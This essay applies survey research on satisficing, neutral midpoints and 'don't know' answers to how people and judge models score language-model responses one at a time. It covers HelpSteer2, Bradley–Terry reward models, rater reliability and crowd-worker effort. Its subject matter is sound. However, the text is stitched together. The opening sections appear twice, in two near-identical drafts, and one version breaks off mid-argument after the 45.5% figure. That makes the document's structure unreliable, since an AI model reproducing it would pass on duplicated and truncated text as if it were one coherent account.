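# Neutral midpoints, "don't know" options and low-effort answering when model responses are rated one at a time

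## What does a rater do when scoring a single response?

Developers of language models commonly have someone score the models' responses to find out how good they are. An absolute rating scores one response on a fixed scale, without choosing between it and another response. The rater is usually a person, but developers also use language models, called judge models. Either way, some responses are hard to score, because the rater finds them neither good nor bad, knows too little to tell, or puts little effort into the score. Survey researchers have studied these problems for decades, mostly with questions about politics and policy.

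Suppose a user asks a model how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. The model says to blot the stain, dab it with diluted white vinegar and put the jumper through a normal 40-degree wash. Below this answer, the rater sees the question "How helpful is this response?" and five buttons, from 1 ("not at all helpful") through 3 ("moderately helpful") to 5 ("extremely helpful"). A sixth button, off to the side, is labelled "cannot judge". The rater may have hundreds more responses to score.

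### From the question to a number

*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides answering an attitude question into four steps. People interpret the question, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings, form a judgment from them, and choose one of the available answers. These steps also describe scoring a single model response fairly well.

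A rater first has to interpret the question, and "helpful" is a vague word. For example, it is unclear whether advice is helpful if it removes a stain but shrinks the jumper. Developers try to settle such questions in written guidelines, but the guidelines don't cover every case. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of 21,362 responses from about 1,000 raters. Partway through, they had to clarify how to score helpfulness when the user's instructions were unclear.

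When people cannot tell what a question is about, they use whatever came before it to interpret it. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure piece of legislation before the US Congress. 27.5% favoured the bill after a block of questions on inflation, compared with 12.5% after neutral questions. A rater who has just scored ten answers about kitchen safety might likewise read "helpful" as "safe".

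Next the rater gathers what is relevant. Tourangeau and Rasinski describe this step as a search of memory, a kind of sampling that favours whatever comes to mind most easily. Someone who ruined a jumper last month thinks of shrinkage at once, while someone else thinks only about the vinegar. Raters of model responses depend less on memory, because they can reread the response and sometimes have time to look things up. A rater who has never washed wool and can't check may have no basis for a score, and the "cannot judge" button is there for that case.

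The rater then has to weigh good stain advice against a risky wash. In the account that Tourangeau and Rasinski adopt, people place each consideration on the dimension in question, give it a weight, and combine the results, perhaps by averaging. Two raters who noticed the same things can still reach different judgments if one cares more about the jumper than the stain.

Last, the rater has to turn the judgment into a number. The scale has no option for "useful, but it could wreck the jumper", so the rater settles on 2 or 3. The rater may then revise the score to fit earlier answers or what seems acceptable to say. For example, a rater who worries about looking harsh may change a 2 to a 3.

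A rater's score can change from one day to the next without any change in their opinion of the response, because a different memory comes to mind first. People also don't always go through all four steps. Tourangeau and Rasinski allow that someone with a ready-made view may just retrieve it, and there is little direct evidence that people work through the steps in order. The scheme is probably best used as a list of places where a score can go wrong. In *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) still found the scheme productive, but wanted it supplemented by work on social pressures and on satisficing, which means giving an answer that seems good enough in order to save effort.

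### What the middle number stands for

On the jumper scale, a 3 means a moderate amount of help. The scale is unipolar, running from none of a quality to a lot of it. Labelling 1 "very unhelpful", 3 "neither helpful nor unhelpful" and 5 "very helpful" would make it bipolar, running from negative through neutral to positive. A rater who thinks the answer is moderately helpful would give it a 3 on the unipolar scale and a 4 on the bipolar one.

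Schaeffer and Presser (2003), in *The Science of Asking Questions*, compare a bipolar scale, from "extremely boring" to "extremely interesting", with a unipolar one, from "not at all interesting" to "extremely interesting". They caution that little is known about whether respondents take "not at all interesting" to cover the whole boring half of the bipolar scale.

One form can include both kinds of scale. The raters in HelpSteer2 scored helpfulness and verbosity from 0 to 4. A 2 for helpfulness meant that the response was partially helpful but missed the user's overall goal in some way, while a 2 for verbosity meant "Average Length". Both are midpoints, the middle category of a scale with an odd number of points, but only the 2 for helpfulness means that something is wrong with the response. A single scale can also mix the two kinds. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) used one for rating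 cover letters that starts at "Not likely at all", which sounds like the zero of a unipolar scale, but has "Neutral" in the middle.

The numbers printed on a scale can change how people read it. Researchers test this with split-ballot experiments, which give random groups different versions of a question, so any difference in the answers larger than chance would produce must come from the wording or layout. In *Rating Scales*, Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991) report an experiment in which 1,032 German adults rated their success in life on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". Half the versions were numbered 0 to 10 and half −5 to +5. On the 0-to-10 scale, 34% chose the midpoint or lower, compared with 13% on the −5-to-+5 scale. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that people took 0 to mean an absence of success and −5 to mean outright failure, which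 few wanted to claim. They advised matching the numbers to the kind of scale intended.

Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025), in *Between two minds*, ran a similar test on 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain and found the opposite shift. They asked how negative or positive the impact of climate change would be, with clearly bipolar end labels on both scales. People gave lower answers on the −5 to +5 scale. For the world as a whole, 82% answered below the midpoint, compared with 71% on the 0-to-10 scale. The effects were small, and Bottoni and Aizpurua suspect the direction depends on the topic.

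In both experiments, though, fewer people chose the midpoint when it was printed as 0 than when it was printed as 5 (9% against 20% in the German survey). So comparing the share of middle answers across scales with different numbering is risky, even if the labels match.

### A midpoint is not a tie

In a pairwise comparison, the rater judges which of two responses is better, and a tie means the rater judged that neither is. The cover-letter study used five-point scales both for comparing two letters and for rating one. A 3 meant "No preference" between the two letters when raters compared them, but "Neutral" about a single letter when they rated it alone.

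If two answers about the jumper each get a 2 on the unipolar scale, both are poor rather than neutral, even though they may well tie when someone compares them. If a single answer gets a 3 and nobody has rated any other, we can't tell from that 3 whether another answer would be better, worse or just as good.

Researchers sometimes turn equal scores into ties. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), GPT-4 scored responses from 1 to 5, and two responses with the same score counted as a tie. But a five-point scale is coarse, so two responses can both deserve a 3 without being equally good. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters score two responses separately and then compare them. When the helpfulness scores were equal, raters still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases.

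I would not read the 45.5% as an exact count of false ties, though.

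## What does a rater do when scoring a single response?

Developers of language models often have someone score the models' responses to measure how good they are. An absolute rating is a score that a rater gives one response on a fixed scale, without choosing between it and another response. The rater is usually a person, though developers also use language models, called judge models. Raters sometimes find a response neither good nor bad, know too little to judge it, or would rather click something and move on. Survey researchers have studied the same problems for decades, mostly with questions about politics and policy.

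For example, a user might ask a model how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. The model's answer is to blot the stain, dab it with diluted white vinegar and put the jumper through a normal 40-degree wash. Below the answer, the rater sees the question "How helpful is this response?" and five buttons, from 1 ("not at all helpful") through 3 ("moderately helpful") to 5 ("extremely helpful"). A sixth button, off to the side, is labelled "cannot judge". The rater may have hundreds more responses to score.

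### From the question to a number

Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divide answering an attitude question into four steps. People interpret the question, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings, form a judgment from these, and choose one of the available answers. These steps apply fairly well to the jumper example.

A rater first has to interpret the criterion, and "helpful" can be hard to pin down. For example, raters could disagree about whether advice is helpful if it removes a stain but shrinks the jumper. Developers try to settle such questions in written guidelines, but the guidelines don't cover every case. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 raters score 21,362 responses for *HelpSteer2*, and partway through they still had to clarify how to score helpfulness when the user's own instructions were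 unclear.

When people cannot tell what a question is about, they may infer its meaning from whatever came before it. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before the US Congress. 27.5% favoured it after a block of questions on inflation, compared with 12.5% after neutral questions. A rater who has just scored ten answers about kitchen safety might likewise read "helpful" as "safe".

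Next the rater gathers what is relevant. In the 1988 account this meant sampling from memory, which favours whatever comes to mind most easily. Someone who ruined a jumper last month thinks of shrinkage at once, while someone else thinks only about the vinegar. Raters of model responses can reread the text and sometimes have time to look things up, so they depend less on memory. A rater who has never washed wool and can't check may have no basis for a score, and the "cannot judge" button is meant for that case.

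The rater then has to weigh good stain advice against a risky wash. People place each consideration on the dimension being rated, give it a weight, and then combine the results, perhaps by averaging. Two raters who noticed the same things can still give different scores if one cares more about protecting the jumper than removing the stain.

Last, the rater turns the judgment into a number. The scale has no option for "useful, but it could wreck the jumper", so the rater settles on 2 or 3. The rater may then adjust the score to fit their earlier answers or what seems acceptable to say. For example, a rater who worries about looking harsh may change a 2 to a 3.

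A rater's score can therefore change from one day to the next while their opinion of the response stays the same, because a different memory comes to mind first. People also don't always go through all four steps. Someone who already has a view may simply retrieve it, and there is little direct evidence that people work through the steps in order. The scheme is probably best used as a list of places where a score can go wrong. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, still found it productive, but saw useful supplements in work on social sources of error and on satisficing (giving an answer that seems good enough to save effort).

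### What the middle number stands for

On the jumper scale, a 3 means a moderate amount of help. The scale is unipolar, running from none of a quality to a lot of it. If the buttons were relabelled so that 1 is "very unhelpful", 3 is "neither helpful nor unhelpful" and 5 is "very helpful", the scale would be bipolar, running from negative through neutral to positive. A rater who thinks the answer is moderately helpful could give it a 3 on the unipolar scale and a 4 on the bipolar one without changing their opinion.

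Schaeffer and Presser (2003), in *The Science of Asking Questions*, illustrate the difference with a bipolar scale from "extremely boring" to "extremely interesting" and a unipolar scale from "not at all interesting" to "extremely interesting". They caution that researchers know little about how respondents interpret "not at all interesting", so it may not cover the whole boring half of the bipolar scale.

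One form can include both kinds of scale. The HelpSteer2 raters scored both helpfulness and verbosity from 0 to 4. A 2 for helpfulness meant that the response was partially helpful but missed the user's overall goal in some way, while a 2 for verbosity meant "Average Length". Each 2 is the midpoint, the middle category of a scale with an odd number of points, but only the 2 for helpfulness is a criticism. Other scales mix the two kinds. One for rating cover letters, in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), starts at "Not likely at all", which sounds like the zero of a unipolar scale, but has "Neutral" in the middle.

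Even the numbers printed on a scale can change how people read it. Researchers test this with split-ballot experiments, in which they randomly assign people to see different versions of a question, so they can attribute a large difference in answers to the versions. In *Rating Scales*, Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991) report an experiment in which 1,032 German adults rated how successful they had been in life on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". One group saw the scale numbered 0 to 10, and 34% of them chose the midpoint or lower, compared with 13% of the group that saw −5 to +5. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that people took 0 to mean an absence of success and −5 to mean outright failure. They advised researchers to match the numbers to the kind of scale they have in mind.

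Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025), in *Between two minds*, ran a similar test in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain and found the opposite shift. They asked more than 3,000 people how negative or positive the impact of climate change would be, using a 0-to-10 scale and a −5 to +5 scale, both with clearly bipolar end labels. The −5 to +5 scale drew lower answers. For the impact on people in the world, 82% of answers on that scale fell below the midpoint, against 71% on the 0-to-10 scale. The differences in means were small, and Bottoni and Aizpurua suspect that the direction of the shift depends on the topic.

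In both experiments, fewer people chose the midpoint when it was numbered 0 than when it was numbered 5 (9% against 20% in the German survey). Comparing the share of middle answers across scales with different numbering is therefore risky, even if the labels match.

### A midpoint is not a tie

In a pairwise comparison, the rater judges which of two responses is better, and a tie means that neither is. The cover-letter study uses a five-point scale for each format. A 3 means "No preference" on the pairwise scale and "Neutral" on the scale for rating a single letter.

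Suppose two answers about the jumper each get a 2 on the unipolar scale. They may well tie if someone compares them, but both are poor, not neutral. If one answer gets a 3 and nobody has rated any others, we can't tell from that 3 whether another answer would be better, worse or just as good.

Researchers sometimes treat equal scores as ties. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), GPT-4 scored responses from 1 to 5, and two responses with the same score counted as a tie. This can hide differences in quality, because a five-point scale is coarse and two responses can both deserve a 3 without being equally good. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters score two responses and then compare them. When the helpfulness scores were equal, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases.

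The 45.5% is only an approximate count of false ties, though, because the form had no option for "equally good" and raters had to favour one response. They favoured the second slightly more often (41.6% of tasks against 36.5%). Some of the apparent preferences may reflect a habit of favouring the second response, or the second responses may have been slightly better.

Comparisons capture finer differences, and people also seem to agree on them more. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had fifteen experts judge 150 Chinese paintings by comparison and by rating, with five experts for each type of painting. Agreement between the experts' rankings, measured by Kendall's W (where 1 means identical rankings), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. It was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalized the number of judgments. But according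 to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), comparing magnifies unimportant differences in tone or style and can produce circular preferences, with A over B, B over C and C over A.

Comparisons alone also cannot show how good anything is. The usual way to turn them into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a reward r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to the jumper question doesn't change them. As Wang, Dong and colleagues point out, this means a response with reward 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response with reward 2 on another. Absolute ratings can be compared across prompts, provided that raters use the scale the same way for each prompt.

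### What the scores are for

One use of these ratings is to train reward models, which predict how good a response is and are then used to train other models. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained a reward model by regression. The model reads a prompt and a response and outputs a number for each attribute, and training reduces the squared difference between those numbers and the human ratings. If the rating is 2, the model is trained to output 2. However, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually train on comparisons and often keep ratings only as metadata.

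The choice between regression and Bradley–Terry reward models may make little difference. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained both kinds on the same responses and tested them on RewardBench, where the model has to pick the better of two responses. The best regression model scored 93.0%, and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch scored 92.7%. A combination of the two methods reached 94.1%.

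Developers can also use scores directly in training. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge marks each criterion in a rubric as met or not met, and the weighted total becomes the reward. Developers can derive a preference between two responses from their totals, but not the reverse.

Filtering also needs absolute scores, since a rule such as "keep everything at 4 or above" compares each response with a fixed score. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) lists thresholding and filtering among the advantages of reward models that score one image at a time. Those models learn from pairwise preferences, so a model can score single items without training on absolute ratings.

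To compare whole systems, *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* reports each system's mean score and its "success rate", the share of responses scored 4 or 5. A 3 therefore counts the same as a 1 in the success rate, but not in the mean.

Rating responses one at a time takes fewer judgments than comparing them in pairs. Ten responses to one prompt need ten ratings but 45 comparisons to cover every pair, and *HelpSteer* (2023), the predecessor of HelpSteer2, gives this as a reason for rating responses independently. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), a judge model needed 2,400 calls to rate a set of exchanges and 32,000 to compare them. To use ratings, however, the researchers had to define a scale so that scores from separate calls would be comparable.

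### Whether the scores are any good

Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result. Researchers check it by having several raters score the same item, or one rater score it twice. The two checks can give different results. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated pairs of responses on five-point scales and rated some pairs again after a long delay. A person's first and second ratings differed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, but the correlation between different people's overall ratings was 0.467, which is moderate at best.

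High agreement can also result partly from how ratings are filtered. Wang, Dong and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and penalizes large gaps more than small ones. For helpfulness, it rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after they clarified the guidelines, removed raters who often disagreed with others, and kept only the three closest of up to five ratings per response. It reached 0.791 after they dropped responses on which raters remained more than two points apart. In total, they excluded about half of the annotations. Clearer guidelines probably helped, but discarding scores that disagree raises agreement regardless of how the raters chose them.

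Validity is how far a measure captures what it is meant to capture. A rater who gives every long response a 4 is reliable but is measuring length. Validity is harder to check than reliability because opinions have no true score to compare against. Schaeffer and Presser suggest thinking of error instead as anything that affects the answers other than what the researcher wants to measure. Helpfulness can be only partly tested. If a response recommends washing a jumper at 40 degrees, someone can test whether that shrinks it, but how much the shrinkage should count against the response is a matter of judgment.

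Split-ballot experiments have the same limit. In the German survey, the numbering changed people's answers, but nobody knows how successful those 1,032 adults had really been, so the difference alone cannot show which version was more accurate.

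## Why do raters settle for a good-enough answer?

A rater might give the stain advice a 3 after weighing the vinegar suggestion against the risk to the jumper, or after glancing at the answer and clicking the middle button. The two 3s look identical in the data. Survey researchers usually explain the quick click with the theory of satisficing, which the psychologist Jon Krosnick set out in 1991.

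The idea comes from Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that people seldom have the information or mental capacity to find the best option, so they look for one that is good enough. Someone selling a house, for example, might accept the first offer above a certain price instead of waiting for the highest. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) applied the idea to survey answers in *Satisficing*. Simon focused mostly on people's ability, whereas the survey version gives equal weight to their motivation.

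### Doing the steps badly, or skipping them

The theory starts from the four steps that Tourangeau and Rasinski described. Someone who does all four thoroughly is optimizing. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, lists reasons for making that effort, such as enjoying the challenge or wanting to help a manufacturer make better products. But a few answers may be enough to satisfy these motives, while many questions remain.

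In weak satisficing, people still go through all four steps, but carelessly. A rater might read "helpful" without recalling the guidelines, notice the vinegar but not the 40-degree wash, form a rough impression that the advice is decent, and click 3 without considering whether 2 fits better.

In strong satisficing, people skip the two middle steps, retrieval and judgment. They read the question superficially and pick an answer that will look reasonable to whoever is collecting the data, without consulting their own opinion. The wording may suggest such an answer, and if it doesn't, they choose arbitrarily.

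Krosnick places careless judging and no judging on a continuum from optimizing to strong satisficing, so no exact point separates them. The distinction still matters for anyone using the scores. A 3 given carelessly carries some information about the response, because the rater formed an impression of it. A rater who skipped the judging would have given the same 3 to a much better or worse response.

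### Six shortcuts

In 1991, Krosnick predicted six strategies for satisficing, or settling for a good-enough answer. Two are usually forms of weak satisficing: choosing the first option that seems acceptable, and agreeing with whatever the question asserts. The other four are forms of strong satisficing: endorsing the status quo, failing to differentiate between the things being rated, saying "don't know" instead of giving an opinion, and choosing at random.

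Choosing the first acceptable option can affect ratings even on a five-point scale. Many opinions cover a range of the scale, and a person in a hurry may take the first point that falls inside it. For example, a rater equally content with a 2 or a 3 for the stain advice would then click 2 if the buttons start at 1, but 3 if they start at 5. In the studies of written rating scales that Krosnick reviewed, order effects, when they appeared, nearly always favoured the earlier options. When interviewers read out a list of unordered options, people tend to favour the last ones instead, probably because those are easiest to remember.

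Asking raters whether they agree that "this response is helpful" can bias them toward agreeing. Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. Krosnick's explanation is that people look for reasons to agree first, and tired people stop before looking for reasons to disagree. That would be weak satisficing, because they still do some thinking. People can also agree out of politeness without considering the statement at all, which would be strong satisficing.

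Endorsing the status quo means choosing an answer like "keep things as they are" when asked about a policy change. When someone rates a single response, there is no exact equivalent, but the closest is probably the midpoint. The midpoint was not among the six strategies Krosnick listed in 1991. By 1999, though, he was listing the neutral point of a scale, along with the status quo and "don't know", as a "safe" answer that lets people avoid considering a riskier one.

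Non-differentiation can occur only when a rater scores several items on the same scale. The items might be the helpfulness, correctness and clarity of one response, or the helpfulness of fifty responses in a row. In either case, the rater can pick a plausible number and give it to every item.

### Three causes, multiplied

In Krosnick's theory, people are more likely to satisfice when the task is hard, when their ability is low and when their motivation is low. Each of these covers a good deal:

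- **Difficulty** includes obscure wording, information that is hard to recall or combine, and distractions.
- **Ability** includes general skill at complex thinking, practice at thinking about the topic, and having a view ready beforehand.
- **Motivation** depends on how much a person enjoys thinking, how important the topic is to them, whether they expect the answers to be useful, and how tired they are.

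The three causes could simply add up, but Krosnick thought they were more likely to multiply. Roberts and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, give the formula as

P(satisficing) = a₁ × difficulty / (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation),

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are weights.

To illustrate the multiplication with invented numbers, suppose a rater has a 5% chance of satisficing on the jumper answer at the start of a shift. Difficulty, ability and motivation all equal 1 in that case, so the combined weights are 0.05. Six hours later, the rater gets a 1,200-word answer, full of code, about why a database keeps locking up. This answer is twice as difficult, which raises the chance to 10%. The rater knows little about databases, so ability falls to a half and the chance rises to 20%. The rater is also tired and wants to go home, so motivation falls to a half and the chance reaches 40%.

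In this example, tiredness added 20 percentage points to the chance of satisficing. On the jumper answer, it would have added only 5, taking the chance from 5% to 10%. If the causes simply added up, tiredness would raise the chance by the same 5 points on both answers. An equally tired database engineer with an ability of 2 would have a 10% chance of satisficing on the long answer. So if the formula is roughly right, a project that can't keep all its raters fresh should at least avoid giving them unfamiliar technical material at the end of the day.

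But the formula can't be literally right. Doubling the difficulty twice more would give a probability of 160%. The three weights also collapse into a single number, a₁/(a₂ × a₃), so they can't express how much ability matters compared with motivation. They would have to be exponents to do that. None of the three causes has a natural unit, either. It is safer to read the formula as a claim that worsening any one cause has a larger effect when the others are already bad.

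### What 141 studies found

Roberts and colleagues reviewed 141 journal articles from 1987 to 2015 that compared the quality of people's answers under different conditions or between different groups. About two-thirds used split-ballot experiments. Task difficulty had a significant effect in 58 of the 78 articles that examined it, motivation in 39 of 57, and ability in 39 of 64. These effects did not always run in the direction that the theory predicts, and some shortcuts fit it much better than others:

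| Answering behaviour | Articles that examined it | Articles with an effect as predicted | Articles with an effect in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring early or late options | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| Saying "don't know" | 38 | 24 | 8 |
| Choosing the middle option | 25 | 9 | 2 |
| Non-differentiation | 37 | 15 | 12 |
| Agreeing | 24 | 8 | 6 |

The evidence mostly supports the theory on the order of options and "don't know" answers, but it is split almost evenly on non-differentiation. This is a problem because researchers often use identical answers to identify people who aren't trying. The count for midpoint answers is 9 to 2 in the theory's favour, but at least 14 of the 25 articles appear in neither column. Roberts and colleagues didn't count null results separately for each behaviour, so we can't tell how many researchers looked for an effect on midpoint answers and found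 nothing.

The evidence that the causes multiply each other's effects is even weaker. Of the 64 articles that examined more than one cause, only half reported a significant interaction, meaning that the effect of one cause depended on the level of another. Some of the others may have tested for interactions but not reported the null results.

But a missing interaction isn't necessarily evidence against the formula. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a researcher who modelled the logarithm of the probability would find separate effects and no interaction even if the formula were exactly right. A proper test would have to specify in advance the scale and how to measure each cause.

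The causes are also hard to measure. When two of the reviewers independently coded the same article, they agreed only 66.7% of the time on whether it had measured motivation (kappa = 0.35). They resolved the disagreements before counting, but if experts can't easily tell whether a study measured motivation, the concept is probably too loosely defined to support precise predictions.

Later work has added personality to the list of motives. In *Personality and survey satisficing* (2023), Sturgis and Brunton-Smith tested whether people low in conscientiousness and agreeableness were more likely to choose midpoints, give identical answers and say "don't know", and found large effects of both traits in face-to-face interviews and self-completed questionnaires. If this carries over to rating, some differences between raters will persist however well a project designs its form.

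Satisficing can be common without ruining the data. In *Assessing survey satisficing*, Vriesema and Gehlbach (2019) found plenty of it in a survey of 409,721 American school students, but it affected data quality less than they had expected.

### Is the theory circular?

Most of these studies do not measure effort. When someone gives thirteen identical ratings, researchers infer that the person was satisficing, then use satisficing to explain the ratings. But the person might have held thirteen similar opinions.

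Krosnick and Alwin wrote in 1987 that they had no clear-cut way to determine whether someone was satisficing. They analysed a national US survey in which several hundred adults rated how important it was for a child to have each of thirteen qualities, such as honesty and good manners. Almost 10% gave all thirteen the same rating. Krosnick and Alwin assumed that people who put in less effort would vary their ratings less, and they found that less educated people did vary theirs less, with a correlation of 0.25 between education and the variance of a person's ratings. This fits the theory, but it could also mean that less educated people really did consider more of the qualities extremely important.

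They also describe a case in which choosing "no opinion" and giving an answer could both be satisficing. In an older experiment, researchers asked Americans whether Russian leaders wanted to get along with the United States and whether Arab nations wanted peace with Israel. People's answers to the two questions were strongly related when the form didn't offer a "no opinion" option. When the researchers offered that option and excluded the people who chose it, the relation fell to zero. Those people may have been avoiding the work of forming an opinion, or they may have been people who would otherwise have made up an answer on the spot. Satisficing theory is consistent with both explanations, so other evidence is needed to choose between them.

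The usual reply is that the theory also predicts who will take shortcuts and when, and these predictions can be proved wrong. Krosnick assembled a lot of evidence on them. People are more likely to agree with statements when the questions are difficult or when they are tired. Towards the end of a questionnaire, they give less varied ratings and say "don't know" more often. They say "don't know" less often when researchers encourage them to try harder. In one experiment, a strong tendency to choose the last option disappeared when people had first answered other questions on the same topic, presumably because this brought what they knew to mind and made careful answering easier.

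These are better tests than comparing people with different levels of education, because education is related to opinions as well as to ability. An honest opinion about how important good manners are shouldn't depend on whether the question comes 5th or 95th.

But one of the predictions, that people try harder on topics that matter to them, has repeatedly failed. In the 1987 study, parents varied their ratings of children's qualities no more than people without children did. Krosnick also reports that order effects and the tendency to agree were no stronger among people who cared less about the topic. "Don't know" answers are more common among people who find an issue unimportant, but such people are also less likely to have an opinion on it. So I would not count on raters to be careful just because a subject interests them.

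Turner, Sturgis and Martin (2015), in *Empirical indicators of survey satisfying*, found that "don't know" answers took significantly longer than other answers, although a shortcut should save time. Rounded numbers, another supposed sign of low effort, also took longer. Some of the people who said "don't know" may have searched their memories, found nothing and reported that accurately, as an optimizer should. But slow answers don't prove careful thought, since someone half watching television can also be slow.

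Researchers disagree about whether rounding is generally a sign of low effort. Gideon, Helppie-McFall and Hsu (2017), in *Heaping at Round Numbers on Financial Questions*, found more rounding among people with low ability or motivation and on harder questions, as satisficing theory predicts. But Holbrook, Anand and colleagues (2014), in *Response heaping in interviewer-administered surveys*, suggest that round answers to some questions may reflect more thought and be more accurate. A rater who gives only multiples of ten on a 100-point scale may be saving effort, or may know that they can't tell a 70 from a 73.

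The reply to the circularity objection works best for order effects. If a researcher randomly reverses the order of the options and the answers shift, some people's answers must depend on more than their opinion. This conclusion requires no assumption about effort, but it doesn't identify those people. The reply works less well for midpoints, "don't know" answers and identical ratings, because each can be an honest answer. Roberts and colleagues also complain that when a study finds no sign of satisficing, researchers tend to conclude that it didn't happen in that survey and seldom consider that the theory might be wrong.

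### Paid crowd workers

Raters of model responses often do the same paid task for weeks, which gives them more time to get bored and more practice at finding shortcuts than most survey respondents, who answer a questionnaire once. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) studied people in a similar position on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked other workers' questions and answers. In the largest dataset, 2,674 workers wrote more than five million descriptions over nine months.

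Hata and colleagues expected quality to drop, but it hardly changed among workers who completed at least 100 tasks. Average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions and from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and answers. Workers who did the checking became about 25% faster while their agreement with the majority stayed at 88% to 89%, so speeding up is weak evidence that a rater has stopped trying.

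A few workers did settle into a routine, repeatedly writing similar sentences that were accurate but general enough to suit almost any picture. Hata and colleagues classed about 7% of the workers who wrote descriptions as satisficing, and about 2% of those who wrote questions. They measured how varied each worker's phrasing was and counted workers as satisficing if they were at least as far below the average as the most varied worker was above it. The cut-off thus depends on a single unusually inventive worker and excludes milder forms of saving effort, so the percentages are best taken as the share of extreme cases.

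One experiment tested whether workers do only as much as they need to get paid. It randomly assigned 1,134 workers to a strict or a lenient standard for the same checking task. Each batch of 58 items included three with known answers. Workers risked rejection if their accuracy on recent known-answer items fell below 96% under the strict standard or 70% under the lenient one. Half the workers could see their own score.

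Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, with no significant difference between them. If workers aimed for the minimum, accuracy under the lenient standard should have fallen towards 70%. However, of the 267 workers who faced the strict standard and could see their score, 200 stopped working once it fell below 96%. A strict standard seems to improve a workforce mainly by driving people out, and some of those people may have been doing decent work.

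This is encouraging, but the known items were deliberately obvious. One asked workers whether "a very tall sailboat" described a picture of a woman in a white dress. Someone could get nearly all of these right while paying little attention to the harder items. The workers also already had good approval records and could leave whenever they liked. Most importantly, an answer in their task could be plainly wrong. A rater who gives a 3 to every passable response is much harder to catch, because a 3 is usually defensible.

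Raters' first few tasks may help to identify who is careful. Among people who wrote at least 200 sets of questions and answers, average accuracy on the first five sets predicted accuracy at the end with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when everyone was assumed to perform at the group average. To apply this to ratings, someone would first have to decide what counts as accurate.

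In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) looked for less extreme shortcuts. They paid 73 people to write difficult multiple-choice questions about short Wikipedia passages, and recorded six possible signs of low effort, including little time spent, few words written and text copied from the passage. Several of these signs were more common among writers who did badly on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Language models that relied on known shortcuts also did better on those writers' questions.

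Malaviya and colleagues conclude that few of their writers never took shortcuts, but their main statistic doesn't establish this. For each of the six signs of low effort, they flagged the quarter of writers who showed it most, and 68% of writers got at least one flag. If the signs were unrelated, 82% would have got one anyway. More informatively, 14% of writers got at least four flags, compared with about 4% if the signs were unrelated. So low effort seems to be concentrated in certain people, although some signs, such as spending little time and writing little, would naturally go together.

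They had less success predicting when people would take shortcuts. Even passage difficulty was not a simple predictor, although difficulty is one of the three causes in Krosnick's theory and had the most consistent effects in the survey studies. One possible reason is that a writer can find an easy fact in a hard passage and ask about that. A rater who must score the whole answer about the database can't avoid the difficult parts as easily, except by skipping them and guessing.

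## What does a rater mean by choosing the middle?

Raters who give a 3 can differ in more than effort. Survey researchers have proposed several things that people can mean by the middle of a scale, and they carry over easily to the stain advice:

- The response is middling. It helps a moderate amount, and the rater knows enough to say so.
- The rater has mixed feelings. The vinegar tip is very good, the 40-degree wash is very bad, and 3 is a compromise.
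- It depends. The wash is fine for some wool and ruinous for the rest, and the user didn't say which they had.
- The rater has no opinion, because they have never washed wool and can't check.
- The rater thinks the response deserves a 2 but doesn't want to commit to that.
- The rater could work out whether it deserves a 2 or a 4, but a 3 saves the trouble.

A 3 can express an opinion about the response, such as a compromise or an "it depends". It can also be a hidden "don't know", which tells us nothing about the response because the rater has no opinion and chooses the midpoint instead of saying so.

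Split-ballot experiments can't separate these meanings. When researchers add a middle option to a question, more people give a middle answer. The counts would be the same whether these were neutral people who previously had to pick a side or people with mild views who now have an easier option. Researchers have to ask people what they meant by choosing the middle.

### Neutral, or no opinion?

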